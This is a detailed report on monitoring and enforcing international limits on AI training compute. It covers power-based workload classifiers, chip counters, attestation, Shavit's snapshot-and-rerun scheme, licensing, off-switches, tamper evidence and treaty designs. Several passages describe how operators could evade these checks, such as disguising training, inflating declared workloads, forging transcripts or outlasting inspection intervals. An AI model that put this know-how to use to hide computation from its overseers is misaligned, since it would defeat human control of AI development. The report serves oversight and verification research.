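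Tests covered four disguises, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having seen them before. The fourth mixed ordinary use of a model with a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small share of its weights. The classifier caught this one 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time with an added rule that flags the brief dip in power as the weights change.

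These measurements come from real hardware, unlike the data-centre simulations, but they cover only one GPU. Putting a probe on every chip in a cluster of 29,000 would take a lot of work, and inspectors would have to protect the probes. A single meter at the building's power supply is much cheaper but gives far less detail.

### Counting operations on the chip

A counter inside the chip would measure compute most directly. Ansari describes three designs:

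- Reuse the counters the chip already has. The H100 can count its floating-point operations and data transfers, but its designers meant these counters for finding faults, and an owner can reach them through the firmware.
- Spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.
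- Put a separate guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it can inspect everything that goes in and out. Its designers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG.

The existing counters would be the cheapest to use and the easiest to cheat. Nobody had manufactured either of the other two designs when Ansari surveyed them. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and sealed guard processors for international ones.

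Even with a reliable counter on each chip, a verifier couldn't work out how much computation went into one model without also knowing which chips worked on it together. In a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP, each of the 29,000 H100s performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations. A chip that answers chatbot users at the same efficiency over the same period performs just as many.

### Signed records of software

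Attestation can help identify the model. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, which could record every job and sign the record with the chip's secret key. Baker and colleagues call such a record a workload certificate, and it would identify the code, data and model by their hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. A verifier could then confirm, without seeing the model's weights, that the model in use is the one that passed a safety test.

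A related technology, confidential computing, protects a program and its data even from the owner of the computer. Two parties can each contribute secret data to a program that both have checked, and receive only the agreed result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on a model.

Certificates are useful against a cheating operator only if they cover everything the chip does. The operator must not be able to switch off the log for one job or delete an entry. The software must also recognise a model's weights when the operator has disguised them. Jobs that use several GPUs are a further obstacle. Ansari reports that confidential computing on the H100 did not support them, though Nvidia planned to add this in a later generation.

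Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies in 2024 alone. A company protecting its data from a cloud provider can accept some of this risk, but a government relying on certificates from a rival's chips faces a greater one, because the rival has the chips in its own buildings and can attack them for years.

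### Monitoring the network

Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data. A network tap is a separate device that copies a random sample of this traffic, which a trusted computer can compare with what the declared job should produce. Inspectors could add some kinds of tap to existing clusters, but the most thorough kind, which would monitor the links between individual chips, would need redesigned hardware. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of confirming from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the declared job.

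An operator would reasonably worry that a tap could also be used to spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that both sides have examined, physically scanning the devices, and strictly limiting what they can transmit.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose limiting the traffic instead of reading it. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a very slow one to the outside. Suppose that connection carries one megabyte a second. At four bytes per token (a word or part of one), it could deliver 250,000 tokens a second to users. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 trillion bytes, so sending one full update to another group of chips would take:

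2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 2 million seconds, or 23 days

Even if the operator compressed the update a hundredfold, it would still take more than five hours. The 128 chips could train a model by themselves, but at the efficiency assumed earlier they would perform only about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

This approach needs no access to code, and Scher and Thiergart think it would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody added a cable. Services that produce video would need faster connections, and some very large models might not run well on 128 chips.

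### Re-running parts of a training run

The methods above look for signs of training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme that would also show whether a developer had described its training truthfully. It works like this:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware pauses and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of this snapshot where the developer cannot change it.
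2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, consisting of the data in order, the settings, and checkpoints (complete copies of the weights saved along the way).
3. The developer gives the verifier hashes of the transcripts. These act as commitments, because any later change to a transcript would no longer match its hash.
4. The verifier picks chips at random from a register of all the developer's chips. Inspectors check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the stored hashes.
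5. For each snapshot, the developer has to say which training run it came from.
6. On a trusted cluster, the developer supplies the real transcript. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the first of each pair, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the second.
7. If the transcript passes, the trusted cluster checks whether the run obeyed the rules, for example on total compute or forbidden data.

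If the developer hides a run, a sampled chip may contain a snapshot that matches none of its transcripts.

#### How many chips to inspect

Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the forbidden run and holds a snapshot from it. The chance that one inspection misses is 1 − q, and the chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − q)^n. So:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose a developer owns a million H100s and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a run of 10^26 FLOP. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average. The chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. That makes q = 0.029 × 0.95 = 0.0276, and the chance of detection grows as follows:

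| Chips inspected | Chance of finding a snapshot |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24% |
| 25 | 50% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 83 | 90% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 165 | 99% |

The first few dozen inspections provide most of the chance of detecting a forbidden run. Raising that chance from 90% to 99% takes about as many additional inspections as reaching 90% did. The number needed depends mostly on the share of chips in the run. If it used only 2,900 of the million, inspectors would need to check 835 chips for a 90% chance of detecting it. If the 29,000 could be anywhere among the world's 20 million or so AI chips, they would need to check about 1,700.

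Shavit estimated that, with 10 million chips worldwide, a 90% chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP run within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would take 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

These numbers hold only if the register of chips is complete and chips are chosen from it at random. They also apply only to runs of at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot from before a run reaches the limit looks the same as one from a lawful run, so the run must continue well past the limit for the verifier to have a good chance of catching it.

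#### False transcripts

After finding a snapshot, verifiers must also check where it came from, because the developer can give a false account. If 10% of the segments in a transcript were false and re-running a false segment always exposed it, re-running 22 randomly chosen segments would give a 90% chance of finding at least one false segment. If 1% were false, the same chance would require re-running 230.

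Re-running may not expose every false segment. Because of small hardware differences, even a true segment gives slightly different results when re-run, so the verifier has to accept results that are only close, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. Researchers have already produced forgeries that passed an earlier version of this test, which was designed to show who had trained a model. Shavit's problem is harder because the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original training.

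Shavit suggests several partial defences. The verifier can keep some of its tests secret. It can also require every run to start from random weights that it can check, which stops a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones. Developers can commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they do not yet know which snapshots the chips will save. But committing to data in advance is difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own data during training. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem, and in 2026 Ansari still rated the approach as needing research.

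Re-running training to check it would also take a lot of computing power and storage. Re-running just 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run would occupy 290 H100s for 100 days, and all of them would have to be in a trusted cluster. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". The developer would also have to store checkpoints, which can each take up terabytes. It would have to do this for small runs as well as large ones, because a single snapshot doesn't show how large its run was.

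### Checking a model in use

A similar check could work for models serving users. The verifier would choose recorded questions and answers at random, run the declared model on the same questions in a trusted cluster, and compare the answers. If one answer in 1,000 came from an undeclared model, and the comparison detected every such answer in the sample, checking about 2,300 answers would give the verifier a 90% chance of finding at least one.

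However, the same model can give different answers to the same question. Operators usually add some randomness on purpose, and they could record and repeat it. Rounding differences are harder to control because they can depend on which other requests the chip was handling at the time. Baker and colleagues outline ways to make the results repeatable.

Ansari finds almost no research on governing this stage. Checking recorded answers reveals nothing about the ones an operator left out of the records.

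### Accounting for every chip-hour

To find unrecorded work, the verifier has to check whether the declared jobs account for nearly all of a cluster's capacity. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. If a cluster had 3 million chip-days available and the verified jobs used 2.9 million, the remaining 100,000 are far too few for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

An operator that wanted to cheat would exaggerate how many chips its lawful jobs need. Suppose it has 60,000 H100s and says its declared work runs on all of them at 20% of peak speed. If the same work could have run at 40%, 30,000 chips would have been enough, and the other 30,000 could have trained a forbidden model without the records showing any idle chips. To detect this, the verifier needs to know how fast each job should run on that hardware, which the operator's engineers will usually know better than an inspector does.

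Power meters could help detect hidden jobs, which use electricity that the declared work doesn't explain. Re-running part of a declared job on the trusted cluster would test whether the declared work is genuine and show how long it should take. Using both checks is stronger than using either alone, because together they cover declared and hidden work.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Now" means working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. "Research" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it. Some mechanisms have two ratings because one version is easier than another.

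| Purpose | Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud billing and usage records | Now |
| Monitoring | Workload classification | Now with cooperative users, near-term against evasion |
| Monitoring | Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Monitoring | Power measurement | Now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
| Monitoring | On-chip operation counters | Research |
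| Monitoring | Chip location checks | Near-term in software, research in hardware |
| Monitoring | Chip registers and supply-chain tracking | Now for trade data, near-term for registers |
| Verification | Attestation of workloads | Research |
| Verification | Proof of training, including Shavit's scheme | Research |
| Verification | FlexHEG records | Research |
| Verification | Remote attestation with licences | Near-term at commercial security, research against states |
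| Verification | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative |
| Verification | Physical inspection | Now |
| Enforcement | Refusal of cloud access | Now |
| Enforcement | Limits on networking | Near-term outside the chip, speculative on it |
| Enforcement | Off-switches in hardware | Research |
| Enforcement | Remote disabling | Research, but politically speculative |
| Enforcement | Export controls | Now |
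| Enforcement | Compute licensing | Now for reporting, research in hardware |
| Enforcement | Controls on chipmaking | Now for equipment, near-term for full production control |

These are one researcher's judgements, based on published work up to early 2026. Later experiments on disguised training support the near-term rating for classification, provided the readings have not been falsified.

Baker and colleagues organise the field differently. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance from start to finish:

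1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps outside the chips
3. sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with re-running declared work
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work.

The layers fail in different ways. An engineer who forges the chips' records may still have a colleague who reports it.

The two assessments differ most on verification that relies on people. Ansari's survey covers hardware, so none of its 20 mechanisms is a whistleblower programme or an interview. Baker and colleagues think these two methods could be ready soonest because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff and threatens the rest.

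They also differ on where to put the technology. Ansari treats on-chip counters as the foundation for every rule based on a compute threshold. Baker and colleagues worry more about the security of a chip that both does the work and reports on it, and see separate devices as a way to avoid that risk. The two positions partly overlap, because the FlexHEG design that Ansari recommends for treaties also relies on a separate processor. But the choice affects the timetable, because new on-chip features would take years to spread, whereas inspectors could attach some outside devices to chips already in use. Those devices therefore depend less on who makes the next generation of chips.

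Ansari seems to rate power measurement more highly than Baker and colleagues, who say that outside sensors still pose unsolved problems, but they are rating it for different tasks. It is easy to notice that a building uses as much electricity as a large cluster, but much harder to prove to a rival government that no hidden training took place inside.

### Why the methods a treaty needs are the least mature

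Ansari considers the core methods for a treaty among many countries to be operation counters, proof of training, FlexHEG records, physical inspection, off-switches and controls on chipmaking. Four of the six are still at the research stage.

Commercial demand explains part of this. Cloud companies developed usage records and access controls because they need them to run their businesses. They also want confidential computing because it reassures customers, but only to the standard that customers will pay for. Very few customers will pay extra for a chip that can prove to a foreign government that it wasn't used for certain computations. Governments would have to fund the development of such chips themselves or order chipmakers to develop them.

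The task is also harder under a treaty. A domestic regulator can order a cloud company to hand over records, question its staff and prosecute it for lying. Under a treaty, the state being checked may control the data centre, the staff and the courts, so the verifier cannot rely on anything that state could have altered. The verifier must also protect the state's secrets from its rivals, and show that something did not happen across a huge number of chips. A classifier that works well for a cloud company can be worthless under a treaty until somebody also finds a way to protect its readings.

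Treaty proposals already rely on inspectors to make up for verification technology that isn't ready. Of the eight detailed proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, four include proof of training and three include re-running declared work. Scher and Thiergart argue that on-site inspection can often replace the unready technology. A government that refuses to install an untested device might still let inspectors count chips and check cables, though it could just as easily object to foreigners in its most valuable data centres.

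Koopmanschap and Barten think a combination of inspectors, cameras, outside sensors, on-chip mechanisms and re-running computations would be enough to check how chips are used at declared sites, because inspectors could insist on switching off any hardware they cannot verify. Confirming that a chip has no power is much easier than confirming what it is computing. But switching chips off stops lawful work on them, so the less reliable the other methods are, the more lawful work the countries that keep to an agreement would lose.

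## Limits built into the chip and protection against tampering

Inspectors can switch off hardware they cannot verify, but that also stops lawful work. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed chips that would apply a rule automatically, so that permitted work could continue without an inspector on site.

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP without approval. A chip could count its operations and sign a record of them. The run could still go past the limit, and somebody would have to read the record and respond. This design gives nobody new power over the chip's owner, but it deters only owners who fear discovery. A chip could instead stop working at the limit unless the run had been approved. That can stop an owner who doesn't care about punishment, but somebody has to hold the power to grant or withhold permission.

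Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five would limit the speed of links between chips, four would require kill switches and three would use licences that expire.

### Licences that expire

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has an unexpired licence from a regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version:

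1. The regulator signs a small file that names one chip and the number of clock cycles it may run. A clock cycle is the basic tick that times a processor's work.
2. The chip checks the signature, its own name and whether it has used this licence before.
3. It records the licence as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops until it gets another licence.

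Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, that lasts:

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) = about 590,000 seconds, or just under seven days

The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can get the licence file by email and carry it to the machine. If a regulator found that chips were missing from a data centre in Malaysia, it could stop renewing their licences, and the chips would stop working within about a week. Nvidia's location software could only show where the chips had gone.

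A licence counted in clock cycles runs out at the same rate whether the chip is training a forbidden model or answering questions about cooking. Offline licensing therefore controls who can use a chip but not what they use it for, so it suits export controls better than limits on training. A regulator could address this by renewing licences only for owners who supply evidence of what their chips have been doing.

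Petrie's version is a firmware update, so it takes up no extra chip area. In April 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that the update could reach already-sold chips within a year. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features. But the firmware version is vulnerable to physical attack, and a more secure hardware version would take two to four years.

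Ansari describes a variant from RAND in which an unlicensed chip slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping. At that speed, 29,000 H100s would do the work of 290. Intel already does something similar commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

### Limits on links between chips

Limiting the links between chips would prevent an owner from combining too many of them into one training cluster. In a scheme called Fixed Set, a chip could exchange data quickly with a list of authorised partners and only slowly with any others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) reports on a workshop of hardware-security and AI researchers that considered using encryption to enforce such limits. If each chip encrypts what it sends, only chips with the right key can use the data.

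Encryption takes some computing power. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, assume about 75 operations for each byte. The H100's fast links carry up to 900 billion bytes per second, so encrypting all of that traffic would use:

900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) = about 3% of the chip's computing power

Encrypting everything that passes between the processor and its memory would use about 11%. Special-purpose circuits might reduce both figures. Encrypted links would also help protect a model from theft, so some developers might want them anyway.

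Choosing the limit is difficult. One proposal, which came out of a BIS request for comment, would allow less than 1 gigabyte per second between an authorised group of chips and the outside. If the group shared one connection of that speed, sending a full update of a trillion-parameter model (2 × 10^12 bytes) would take about 33 minutes. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, though their model was a hundredth of the size. A developer using similar methods might still be able to train across many groups under this limit.

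A much lower limit, such as the 1 megabyte per second in Scher and Thiergart's example, would make this far harder but could block legitimate scientific computing. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training without affecting other work, and rated limits built into the chip as speculative.

### Thousands of small locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the processor. Each block would control a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data. If a block stopped, the chip would produce wrong results, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks, rather than a single lock, without damaging the circuits around them.

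Each block generates a random number and requests a licence valid only for that number. If the licence's signature is genuine, the block adds to its allowance, which falls with each operation and resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. The main version of the block stores only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who extracted the key could not use it to forge licences.

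About 0.5% of an H100 would be enough to hold 10,000 blocks. Ansari thinks the allowance of 40,000 transistors per block is tight, because protection against physical attack also takes up space. But even if that protection tripled the size of every block, they would occupy only 1.5% of the chip. The extra design work and testing may be a bigger obstacle than the space. No one has built the blocks, and manufacturers could not add them to finished chips.

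### A supervising processor in a sealed enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), the sealed case with a guard processor described earlier, could apply much more detailed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the guard a "guarantee processor". This processor can check data and instructions against a rule, encrypt outgoing data and sign a statement about what the chip did.

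The same device could either report or refuse. In its reporting mode, it might certify that a model's training stayed below a FLOP limit without disclosing the exact total. In its refusing mode, it might:

- stop a training run that passes the limit without approval
- require safety tests during training, and block further training if the model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities
- let a model's weights leave only in encrypted form, so that they work only on other approved devices.

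Firmware updates could change the rules. For example, the guarantee processor might block the chip unless its owner installed an update every three months, which would also keep its security up to date.

A chip with built-in limits still could not enforce some rules. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI model looking for weaknesses in a computer system. The computation can be the same whether the user plans to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

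Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that data centres might accept a 1–2% increase in cost under normal conditions, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. These figures are not estimates of what the device would cost. The enclosure is a particular problem because a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape without leaving an opening for tools. Repairs are also difficult if one enclosure holds a whole rack, because technicians cannot open it each time a chip fails. The owner may therefore have to install spare chips from the start.

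Parts of the design already exist. One prototype uses detailed power measurements, and companies have sold sealed enclosures for small security processors for decades. Four devices on sale in April 2025 had the top rating under the main American standard, according to Petrie and Aarne. Nobody has combined these parts into a secure FlexHEG for frontier training. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complicated their rules can be.

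AI companies may pay for some of the development of secure chips to protect their own models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that run only approved, signed code and protect a model even if someone attacks the hardware. Much of this technology could also support a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). But a company protecting its model would want to hold the keys used to approve code itself, whereas a regulator enforcing a limit would have to hold at least some of them.

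Baker and colleagues' worry about chips that check their own work is partly commercial. Better security can mean a slower chip or a later release, and one expert they interviewed said it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to accept these tradeoffs.

### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident

A tamper-proof device keeps enforcing its rules whatever its owner does to it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set out the original idea and proposed that even highly sophisticated physical tampering should fail unless it left the device permanently unusable. A tamper-evident device meets a lower standard. Its owner may succeed in tampering with it, but doing so leaves a trace that an inspector can find, such as a broken seal.

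No product is known to be tamper-proof against a determined government. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat today's best enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

Ansari argues that the standard should depend on the opponent, and divides opponents into three classes:

- Commercial opponents are companies trying to avoid fees or reporting duties. They would mostly look for flaws in software and licence checks, and existing protections such as signed firmware could in principle stop them.
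- Non-state opponents are well-funded groups in countries with little oversight. They could attack some hardware physically, but not on an industrial scale.
- State opponents have specialised laboratories that can take chips apart and alter them. They might also interfere with the design or manufacture of a whole production run.

Ansari thinks that evasion by companies and non-state groups only needs to cost more than compliance, while evasion by states should leave evidence. The model is the IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA can't physically stop a government from misusing its own reactor, so it uses inspections, records, cameras and seals to make secret misuse likely to be detected.

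This is a sensible standard for reporting, and much easier to meet than requiring a chip that no state can break. But Ansari's claim that even a state couldn't afford to alter thousands of chips one by one is unproven. The 29,000 H100s in the worked example cost about $1 billion on release. If altering each one cost $10,000, that would add $290 million, which a large government could afford for a project it considered vital. The cost per chip would have to be far higher to be a serious obstacle.

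Seals also don't protect against a flaw that someone added in the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews ways to check chip manufacturing, concludes that no single technique is sufficient, and recommends combining several. One possible check is to take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design.

### The time between tampering and discovery

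Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects it in time. As with the snapshots in Shavit's scheme, inspectors would not need to examine many chips. If an operator had altered 29,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site, and inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, a random sample of 20 would give them a 96% chance of finding at least one.

How often they visit matters more. Suppose surprise visits come at random times. The chance that a forbidden run finishes before anyone arrives is e^(−length of the run ÷ average time between visits). For a run of 10^26 FLOP, this gives:

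| Average time between visits | Run of 100 days on 29,000 H100s | Run of 10 days on 290,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 76% | 97% |
| Three months | 33% | 90% |
| One month | 4% | 72% |

An operator with a very large cluster could therefore finish training between monthly visits more often than not. Later discovery might lead to sanctions, but it would not undo the training, and the operator could already have copied the model to other sites. The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weaker here because a government that diverts nuclear material still has to turn it into a weapon, which gives others some time to react, whereas a trained model can be used or copied at once.

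Remote signals could help inspectors detect tampering sooner. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device could regularly send a signed "all OK" message, and that inspectors should investigate if one fails to arrive. They also describe enclosures whose physical properties generate the device's secret key. Opening such an enclosure destroys the key, so the device can no longer sign anything. With daily messages, inspectors might learn of a problem within a day instead of months. They would then have to find out whether the cause was tampering or a fault such as a broken cable, and an operator could keep training models while they investigated.

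How much delay is acceptable depends on what a cheat could gain from it, so no single inspection interval would be right for every agreement. In a simple game-theoretic model, Petrie and colleagues find that an agreement would be stable if the parties detected cheating soon enough to keep the cheat's chance of winning the AI race at 75% or less, estimated the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more, and did not consider winning much better than keeping the existing balance of power. Nobody knows whether governments would meet those conditions.

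Discovering tampering quickly does not stop a government that is willing to break an agreement openly. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes between opponents who barely try to cheat, those who cheat in secret and those who cheat openly. Petrie and Aarne conclude that tamper evidence is enough to verify what chips have done, but that a binding promise about future use needs a tamper response, a mechanism that permanently disables the chip before its owner can remove the limits.

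Ansari's standard is therefore enough for chips that report how they are used, but not for chips meant to block certain uses. A state could remove an off-switch that is only tamper-evident, though doing so would leave proof. Yet Ansari also lists off-switches among the core methods for a treaty. They might still stop companies and thieves, but against a state they might do little more than reveal tampering.

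A tamper response that destroys the chip will also destroy working hardware when there is a false alarm. If one chip in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, the owner of a million H100s would lose about $34 million worth of chips annually, at their release price. A less drastic response would erase the device's secrets but leave the chip repairable.

### The kill-switch objection

Nvidia publicly rejected built-in off-switches in August 2025. Chinese regulators had just summoned its executives over possible tracking functions in the H20, while American politicians were proposing to require tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the reply, which the company published in English and Chinese.

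Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who took it over could disable equipment in hospitals, air-traffic systems and data centres. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users distrusted it because the government had access. Nvidia compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, but it accepts optional software that the customer controls.

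Supporters reply that none of this has to be secret. CNAS says on-chip controls need no hidden monitoring or back doors, and points out that the iPhone already uses similar technology to block unauthorised apps. A buyer would know about the licence before paying for the chip, and independent experts could examine the design. Petrie and colleagues would also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

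These replies deal well with the charge of secrecy but less well with the danger of a single point of failure. If each of Petrie's security blocks needed a new licence every day, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 10 billion licences a day, or about 116,000 a second. Computers can sign licences that fast, but the keys would be harder to protect than keys kept in a vault, because they would be in constant use on machines that receive outside requests. A thief with the keys could license any chip, and if the authoriser lost them, every chip that depended on them would eventually stop working.

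Petrie would reduce the risk by keeping backup keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licences that last for days, so that a short network failure would not stop a data centre. Longer licences make accidents less harmful but weaken the limit, because a stolen chip keeps working until its licence expires. A 100-day licence could cover an entire forbidden training run.

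Coercion is a harder problem because it can happen when the system works as designed. A government that issues licences can withhold them during a trade dispute, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving anyone that power. Nuclear safeguards offer no precedent, since the IAEA cannot switch off a country's reactors.

The usual safeguard is to share the keys, so that several governments must approve a licence. This prevents one government from licensing whatever it likes, but it can't remove the power to withhold approval. If three governments must all agree, any one of them can stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign, and if two out of three are enough, two can act against the third. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse", and say that devices set only to report would give states no new power to coerce.

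In a press report that CNAS (2024) reproduced, Tim Fist of CNAS defended built-in controls by noting that treaties limiting nuclear tests depended on seismometers to detect underground explosions. Because a seismometer can detect a test but cannot prevent one, the comparison is a much better argument for chips that report activity than for chips that block it.

Some customers might accept a chip with built-in limits if they could not get one otherwise. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable controls could reduce the need to extend export restrictions to more countries, though governments might demand extremely high confidence in the controls before relaxing any restrictions. A cloud company in Malaysia might prefer a licensed chip to a long wait for an export permit. A government choosing hardware for its own ministries would have more reason to worry about who could switch it off.

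The dispute has already affected legislation, as the Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches shows. Nvidia has also shifted its position slightly and now plans to require many foreign cloud companies to install monitoring software that had been optional.

### Development time and chips already in use

The estimate that Ansari cites, of 18 months to four years for development and four more for wide deployment, comes from CNAS's researchers.

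Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range by a different calculation. They estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make older chips uncompetitive for frontier training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If the main manufacturers began in December 2026, older chips would become uncompetitive between mid-2030 and late 2034. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Onni Aarne worked on both.

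Old chips would still matter under a rule with a fixed threshold. If the world's AI computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would make up less than 3% of the total four years later. In theory, they would still be enough for nearly 700 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Many of these chips will break or become too expensive to run, but a government planning a secret project could keep some.

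There are several ways to cover chips that have no built-in limits:

- The designer could add offline licensing through firmware. The owner has to install it, and a smuggler has every reason not to.
- The data centre could replace each server's network card with one that acts as a guarantee processor. Amazon already uses its own network cards in Nvidia systems.
- Inspectors could seal racks and watch them with cameras, in effect treating the whole data centre as the enclosure.
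- Inspectors could monitor everything that enters or leaves the cluster.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for monitoring the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster. Taps on every data cable would record hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it in a secure facility. The aim is to make it practically impossible to get the results of secret work out through those cables. The system doesn't depend on how the chips work inside, so it could cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. It also wouldn't need a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

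Add-on devices are easier to separate from the chip than circuits inside it, so they depend more on seals, cameras and inspectors for protection. Even so, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that separate, narrow-purpose hardware could make it possible within a few years to verify work in data centres, if governments made a serious effort. These devices would not help with chips in buildings that inspectors do not know about.

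## International agreements that rest on control of chips

Export controls let the United States decide which chips a Chinese company may buy, but they don't limit what American companies train. An agreement to prevent dangerous AI would have to limit companies in both countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

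An agreement would therefore need rules that bind both the countries that supply chips and those that buy them, a body to apply the rules, and checks on every party. Existing law offers little to build on. Ansari points out that both the EU's AI Act and the American reporting rules of 2023, since revoked, relied on developers' own figures for training compute. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is a place for discussion and has no inspectors. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first AI forum to include all 193 member states.

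### Chips in return for safety standards

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes turning the export controls into a reward for safe development. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that comply with the IAEA's safeguards. Belfield's version has two parts:

- An International AI Agency would write safety and security standards for training frontier models and check that countries followed them.
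- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

A country that lost access could regain it by correcting the problem. The agreement would set no ceiling on training. National regulators would decide whether to allow a large training run, and the agency would make their standards consistent. It would also promote AI, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy.

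Belfield proposes building the agreement in stages. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a register of chips. Random audits would come next, then hardware features such as location checks. Members would not withhold chips to enforce the agency's standards until the last stage.

The threat to withhold chips is strong because stockpiled chips fall behind within a few years. But the threat works much better on buyers than on suppliers. If the agency found that an American company had broken the standards, the other members would have to cut off the United States, which designs most of the chips and could easily retaliate. In practice, American compliance would depend on American regulators. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably start without China, so the agreement might leave out the country most able to build frontier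 AI on its own.

Belfield's supporting evidence includes outdated assessments that smuggling is "relatively small and insignificant". Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is too large to fit that description.

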